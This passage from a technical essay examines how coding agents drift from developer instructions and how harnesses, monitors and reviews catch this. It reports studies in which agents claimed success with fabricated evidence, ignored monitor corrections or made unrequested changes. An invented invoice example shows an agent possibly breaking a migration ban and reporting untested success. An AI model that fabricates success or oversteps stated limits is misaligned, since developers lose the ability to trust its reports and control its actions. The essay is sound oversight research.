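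This agreement doesn't include the developer. If the planner decides that invoices should use the exchange rate on the day of viewing, the generator will build that and the evaluator will confirm that it works. All three agents can do their jobs well and still give the developer the wrong invoices. She should see the specification, or at least its assumptions, before the generator starts.

The evidence for both designs is thin. The first article reports what Anthropic's engineers observed and gives no success rates with and without the harness. The second compares a single agent with the three-agent harness on one request, to build a tool for making retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. Anthropic's own engineer judged the harness's tool to be much better, but one example can't show whether the planner, the evaluator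 or the extra computation made the difference. Anthropic later removed the division into stages when it used a stronger model, so some of the design had compensated for the earlier model's weaknesses.

The ProjectGuard results are better evidence that an external record helps. However, ProjectGuard also gave the agent a selected brief before each request, which a plain progress file doesn't do.

### Specifications that go out of date

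A specification kept in the repository can outlast any single task. It records what the software should do, so a later agent can tell deliberate behaviour from an accident. For example, `total` might always be in euros even when customers see another currency. An agent could reasonably mistake this for a bug and change it, unless the specification records that outside programs depend on `total` being in euros.

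A document can become wrong when the code changes and nobody updates it. Suppose the old specification still contains the sentence "all invoice amounts are in euros" after the new feature is finished. Six months later, an agent working on the PDF template follows that sentence and removes the yen, undoing the change the developer had asked an earlier agent to make.

Instruction files give some idea of how slowly such documents change. In the data that Voria and colleagues assembled, 676 versions of instruction files covered 10,763 commits, or about 16 commits per version. That leaves many opportunities for a file to become wrong without anyone looking at it, although it doesn't show that the files were wrong, since most commits don't require a new instruction.

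Updating the specification in the same patch as the code is the simplest protection, because a reviewer then sees both. Linking each important statement to a test also helps. If the specification requires `total` to stay in euros and a test checks a Japanese customer's invoice, a later change that breaks the rule will fail the test. Aporia links each entry in its Decision Bank to a test in this way. Reasons are harder to test but just as useful to record. If the specification says "Keep `total` in euros because outside programs read it", a future developer can check whether those programs still do before she removes the rule.

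When the specification and the code disagree, an agent shouldn't automatically rewrite either to match the other, because the code may have a bug or the specification may be out of date. The commit history will sometimes show which changed last and why. If it doesn't, the agent should ask the user.

### The invoice request as a record

The record below is an invented example for the invoice task. It shows the work partway through, after the developer has answered the question about the CSV export.

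```text
GOAL (the developer's words)
Show invoices in each customer's own currency.

CONSTRAINTS (only the developer can change or lift these)
1. Keep the existing API fields unchanged.
2. Don't run the database migration until I have looked at it.
   Status: in force. The developer has not looked at the migration yet.

ASSUMPTIONS (made by the agent, not confirmed)
1. Convert at the exchange rate on the day of issue, as the
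   credit notes do.
2. "Unchanged" covers values too, so `total` stays in euros.
3. Old invoices stay in euros.
4. Constraint 2 does not cover the temporary test database.

DECISIONS (made by the developer)
1. Add a currency column to the CSV export.
   Source: her answer to the agent's question.

COMPLETION CHECKS
[ ] At 160 yen per euro, a 100-euro invoice for a customer in
    Japan shows 16,000 yen on the PDF, without decimals.
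[ ] The API still returns 100 in `total` for that invoice.
[ ] Every row of the CSV export names its currency.
[ ] All tests pass after the last edit, and the final report
    lists every old test that changed.
[ ] The migration is ready for the developer to look at, and
    nobody has run it on real data.
```

The goal and constraints are in the developer's own words because a paraphrase can change their meaning. A plausible summary of her rule, such as "Prepare and apply the migration after review", turns a ban into a task and leaves it unclear who does the review.

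Listing assumptions separately from decisions keeps an agent in a later session from mistaking a guess for a decision. In a single list, the exchange-rate rule would look settled, though it was only a guess based on the credit notes. If the developer confirms the rule, the agent moves it to the decisions and notes where she said so. A vague "looks good, carry on" should change neither the assumption nor the status of the migration.

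The steps of the plan belong in another file, since the agent may rewrite them every few minutes and the developer's rules should stay unchanged. The harness can load the record at the start of each context window and after each compaction, and repeat the second constraint just before any database command. The record is short, so this adds few tokens.

Once the developer has approved the migration and accepted the work, she or the agent should close the record and move anything worth keeping, such as the rule about `total`, into the specification.

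## Catching departures during a run and checking the finished work

A written record lets a reviewer see what the developer asked for, but the agent may have spent an hour building on a mistake by the time she opens it. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when such mistakes happen. They collected runs of seven models in three harnesses on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, which scores only the final state of the system. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed.

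### When a run starts to fail

The researchers marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered (the lock-in), and the first visible sign of trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each run and decided every label themselves. They agreed well, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, and the agent assumed the command had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, where it wrote every page. The mistake first became visible at step 23, when Git reported that the folder contained no repository.

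The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. The median gap between the error and lock-in was only one step, which can differ from the distance between their medians because the gaps varied so much. About 39% of errors left no time for recovery, while 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

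Lock-in means only that the agent didn't recover, and a better agent might have. The people labelling the runs also knew how each one ended, which can make an early mistake look more decisive than it was.

In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common cause was a false assumption about the task or the system (30.7%), and another 14.9% came from neglecting a stated requirement. Lack of knowledge or skill explained 32.8%. One agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which meant a program was missing, but it concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder and created it elsewhere.

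Few agents stopped soon after lock-in.

| What the agent mostly did after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

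Fabrication appeared in 26% of failed runs, including those where it occurred alongside the other behaviours. In 84% of the runs with fabrication, it began at or after lock-in, so a confident claim of success late in a troubled run deserves particular suspicion.

About 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error, usually within about five steps. Agents responded to an error signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that responding to signals is what separates successful runs from failed ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts only responses before lock-in, and in failed runs the first signal often came after lock-in.

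The researchers also tested whether a monitor could catch failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of 600 runs and judged whether each had already passed lock-in. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. For neglected requirements, the share it caught rose from 3% to 22%. The monitor flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

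A monitor for the invoice task would therefore need the developer's instructions as well as the agent's actions. The exact timings may not apply here, since they were measured on terminal tasks with models from 2025.

### A second model that sends corrections

Meta uses a monitor of this kind in its programmers' coding sessions. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that reads the session so far at fixed intervals, every five steps in one experiment, while the main agent keeps working. The monitor looks for loops, repeated tool errors and departures from the user's instructions. When it finds one, it writes a short correction, which the harness inserts into the agent's context as a reminder that the user doesn't see.

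In one session, the user asked for a code review with a particular tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent began reading the changes itself. The monitor reminded it of the instruction, and the agent ran the tool.

Before Meta introduced corrections, its classifiers flagged 29.2% of about 43,000 sessions for such problems. In 16% the agent had not followed instructions, and in 6.6% it had made unrequested changes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often.

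To measure recovery, another model read the 15 steps after a correction and judged whether the problem had stopped and the agent was making progress. The recovery rate was 90.9% in sessions with one correction and 79.1% in sessions with several.

The first figure overstates how well corrections work. If a correction fails, the monitor will often send another, which moves the session into the second group. Some agents would also have recovered without help, as Nanda and colleagues noticed when a correction arrived late. And an agent can stop looping but still write code that the user doesn't want.

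A randomised comparison gives better evidence. For 15 days, Meta switched the corrections on for half of its traffic. In that half, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens. These averages include sessions with no problem to correct, so the effect on sessions with problems was probably larger. In a separate test, the monitor found problems in 18.6% of its checks when it sent no corrections and 15.1% when it did.

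Four members of the team read a sample of the sessions that didn't recover after a correction. The agent had ignored the correction in 37% of them and ended the task too early in another 22%. About 15% of all corrected sessions didn't recover, so if the sample is representative, agents ignored the correction and failed to recover in roughly 6% of corrected sessions.

Because the agent doesn't wait for Wink's monitor, a reminder about a dangerous command, such as the migration, might arrive after the command has finished.

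### Rules that detect a stuck agent

LivePlan can block an action before it happens. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), some of whom also did the work on plan compliance described earlier, describe it in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. They argue that a model asked both to look for problems and to give advice tends to find a problem even in a run that is going well. LivePlan therefore uses an ordinary program to look for problems, and a language model gives advice only when the program finds one.

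| Signal | What the program looks for | What happens to the proposed step |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | About seven steps in a row in one phase, such as testing | It goes ahead, with advice added afterwards |
| Repetition | A return to an earlier action, such as reopening the same file | It goes ahead, with advice added afterwards |
| Oscillation | The same cycle of actions or thoughts over and over | The harness blocks it and gives advice |
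| Skipped phase | Editing before locating the bug, or submitting without a patch or a test | The harness blocks it and gives advice |

The limit of seven steps comes from earlier runs, where the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps when the run succeeded and 7.6 when it failed. The difference is small, so it makes sense that stagnation leads only to advice. After five blocks in a row, the harness lets the next step through so that the run can't stall completely.

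Some advice is a standard message, such as a suggestion, after a long search, to reproduce the bug. A stronger model instead recommends a specific next step, based on the bug report and the agent's recent actions, if at least five steps have passed since its last advice.

In one task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch and then had trouble setting up tests for it. Without help, it kept trying until it gave up at step 55. With LivePlan, the program detected stagnation at step 22, and the advisor told the agent to leave the tests and recheck the main logic. The agent finished with a correct patch at step 33.

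The table shows the share of Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro that each model solved. In the middle column, the same advisor reviewed the run every five steps, whether or not there was any sign of trouble.

| Model | No advice | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

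LivePlan raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 5 to 11 percentage points. Much of the gain probably comes from simply having a stronger model's help, since regular advice also worked. The middle column is a rough stand-in for Wink, which the researchers couldn't run.

LivePlan's gains fell to between 3.4 and 9.9 points when Liu and colleagues kept only the tasks on which the unaided agent got the same result twice. The researchers call these gains comparable to the original ones, but the new gains are more than a third smaller. For Gemini, LivePlan's lead over regular advice nearly disappeared (18.8% against 18.3%).

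LivePlan seems less likely than regular advice to turn a success into a failure. On SWE-bench Pro, each model failed 2 to 7 tasks with LivePlan that it had solved alone, compared with 11 to 17 with regular advice.

In nearly all of LivePlan's failures of this kind, the agent didn't follow correct advice. In another Ansible task, the advisor named all five parts of the correct fix. MiniMax-M2.5 made some of the changes, later decided one was wrong, reverted it and submitted a partial patch. Some agents also repeated a blocked action until they reached the limit.

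These signals measure progress, not whether the agent follows instructions. They wouldn't flag an invoice agent that writes the migration, runs it at once and moves on. LivePlan does let users add their own signals, so the developer could block migration commands outside the test database. Liu and colleagues didn't test rules of this kind.

### Showing the agent's decisions to the user

Wink and LivePlan send their corrections to the agent. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents Sidecar, a browser extension from Google DeepMind that instead shows the user what the agent is deciding. It is designed for waits of a few minutes, when people either watch a log they can't follow or switch to other work.

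Sidecar reads the run and lists choices the user never specified, with links to the code or reasoning behind them. For the invoices, it might show "Converts at the exchange rate on the day of viewing". The user can ask about a choice in a side chat or prepare a message to the main agent. Sidecar itself can't change the code, and several participants liked being able to think aloud without triggering any action.

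Sixteen people each completed two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web applications and half made videos. Six noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One person building a browser game realised partway through that they wanted a different game, and was able to intervene. Without Sidecar, the same participant understood what the agent was making only after seeing the result.

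People spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's tab with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. They also found the work more mentally demanding with Sidecar (a median of 5 out of 7, compared with 2.5). One designer wanted to hear about decisions on fonts and spacing, not about an algorithm. Similarly, a developer might want a list that includes the exchange rate but leaves out the variable names.

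The study didn't measure whether the finished products were closer to what people wanted, and none of the participants were maintaining an existing codebase. They were also at their screens, so the study offers little guidance for an overnight run.

### A bad attempt or a hard task

If a run seems to be going badly, the harness could also stop it and start again. That only makes sense if the early signs come from a problem with this particular attempt. They may just mean that the task is hard, in which case the next attempt will probably fail too.

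Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, separated these possibilities using 147,002 runs, which included many repeated attempts at the same tasks. A monitor gave each unfinished run a score for how likely it was to succeed. The usual way to judge such scores is to pair successful runs with failed ones and count how often the successful run has the higher score. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers then calculated the same figure using only pairs from the same task:

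within-task score = (correctly ranked pairs + half of the ties) / (all pairs of a success and a failure on the same task).

Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times each, and succeeds nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. A monitor that ignores what happens in each run gives every easy attempt 0.9 and every hard attempt 0.1. Across all 100 pairs of a success and a failure, it scores 0.90, which looks excellent. But within each task every pair is a tie, so its within-task score is 0.50, which means it can't tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

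Real monitors had the same weakness. After 20,000 tokens, a model that used the bug report and counts of the agent's actions, such as edits and tests, scored 0.61 across tasks in the largest dataset. Within tasks, it scored between 0.49 and 0.50 in all four combinations of model and harness. A small language model trained to compare attempts at the same task also scored 0.50. The agents had already been active by then, and had executed a test in 88% of the runs in that dataset.

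The signs improved slowly as the runs went on. In the same dataset, the within-task score reached 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going.

Restarting didn't help either. The researchers used the recorded runs to work out what would have happened if the harness had stopped some of them at 20,000 tokens and started again, with both attempts sharing one token limit. Letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 variants, and seven others were ties. With SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 and a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while restarting the lower-scoring half of the runs solved 20.7%.

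In that setting, using the monitor's scores to choose which runs to restart still beat restarting at random by about 2 percentage points. But 1.75 of those points came from leaving easy tasks alone, and only about 0.24 came from choosing the weaker attempts at a task, so the gain is weak evidence that the monitor recognised bad attempts. In two of the four settings, random restarts did better.

A restart may be more useful if it keeps the earlier work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite another system that solved 71.8% of tasks when new attempts kept the code edits from earlier ones, and 66.8% when they started from scratch. They also report that *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found the same weakness in early predictions. The two studies share an author and some data, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

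These results can be consistent with the finding that decisive errors come early. Zhao and colleagues identified those errors with the whole run in front of them, and their own monitor caught few failures in time. A decisive mistake at step 7 can look reasonable when the agent makes it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only simple monitors and open models, so a strong model that can reason about the code might do better.

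Predicting failure is also harder than noticing a broken rule. The invoice harness can detect that the agent is about to run a forbidden migration without estimating the chance that the task will succeed. Checks of that kind are probably a better use of effort for keeping the agent to the user's intent.

### Checking a finished run

A developer can check a finished run in five steps. She needs her own messages, the diff and the log of commands.

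1. List the requirements and constraints, including any decisions made during the run.
2. Match every change in the diff to an item on the list.
3. Look for requirements with no change and changes with no requirement.
4. Compare each claim in the agent's report with the commands in the log.
5. List the assumptions in the code that the report doesn't mention.

She should write the list before reading the agent's report, because she could easily forget the CSV export if the report leaves it out. She should match the list against the changes block by block, since one file can contain both a necessary change and an unrequested one. A constraint such as the migration ban won't match any change, so she has to check it against the log.

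Suppose the invoice agent reports: "Invoices now show each customer's currency. All tests pass. I have not run the migration." During the run, the developer had also asked for a currency column in the CSV export. She might check the work like this.

| Item | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: show the customer's currency | The data model and PDF template changed, and the log includes a test invoice in yen | Met |
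| Constraint: keep the existing API fields unchanged | `total` still returns euros, and the serializer has a new field, `local_total` | Met, but she should confirm that she wants the new field |
| Decision: name the currency in the CSV export | No change to `reports/export.py` | Missing |
| Constraint: don't run the migration before she looks at it | Step 31 started the application, whose start-up script applies pending migrations | Possibly broken |
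| Change: new rounding in `billing/tax.py` | No requirement mentions tax | Ask why, or remove it |
| Claim: all tests pass | The last test run was at step 48 and the last edit at step 52 | Unsupported, so run them again |
| Assumption: customers without a currency get euros | A default value in the data model | Confirm or change |

The fourth row is the most urgent. The log contains no migration command, and the agent may sincerely have reported that it didn't run one. But the log records what the agent typed, which might not show everything a command did, so the developer has to check the database. In Django, `showmigrations` shows which migrations have been applied.

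Tax on yen amounts may need different rounding, so the tax change may be correct. Removing it and rerunning the tests, as in the over-editing study, gives a hint about whether it's needed, but the developer should also ask what would go wrong without it.

This might take 15 minutes for a six-file patch. On a larger job, a second model could do most of the matching, much like the evaluator agents described earlier. That model should get the developer's original messages, and she should still check the irreversible actions herself.

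Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. The evidence for it is about its parts, such as how often false reports occur and how much it helps to give a monitor the requirements. The procedure also can't reveal a requirement that the developer never thought of. If something looks wrong, the beginning of the log is a good place to start reading, since half of the decisive errors in the terminal study happened by step 7.

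### What the trajectory adds to the diff

A reviewer can see from the trajectory, but not from the diff, that the agent edited the code after its last test, or wrote a correct fix and then deleted it. However, few people will read hundreds of steps of raw log.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a way to condense a run into a graph called a Graphectory, in which each distinct action is a point. One set of links records the order of the actions, and another records where they took place, from directory to file to block of code. If the agent keeps returning to the same action, the graph contains a loop. A shorter version, the Langutory, reduces the run to its sequence of phases. LivePlan uses both to detect its signals.

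For the invoice run, the sequence might end "edit, test, edit, report". A reviewer could see that the agent made its last edit after its last test without searching the log for step numbers.

TraceProbe, presented in *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), also converts raw logs into standard actions and labels the effect of each one by fixed rules. It searches a single run for recurring bad patterns, and it compares a run with a reference run to find where they diverge. If one attempt at a task succeeded and another failed, a reviewer can go straight to that point. The comparison also shows that runs with equally successful patches can differ in how much failed work they contain and how early they make progress.

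The paper does not claim that this explains why a particular run failed. The point where two runs diverge may be a harmless difference in style, and the real mistake may come later. The paper calls for studies that combine the tool with human diagnosis and test whether changes to prompts or tools then improve the agent.

These methods also don't account for what the user wanted, so in a graph of the invoice run, the command that started the application at step 31 would look like any other command.
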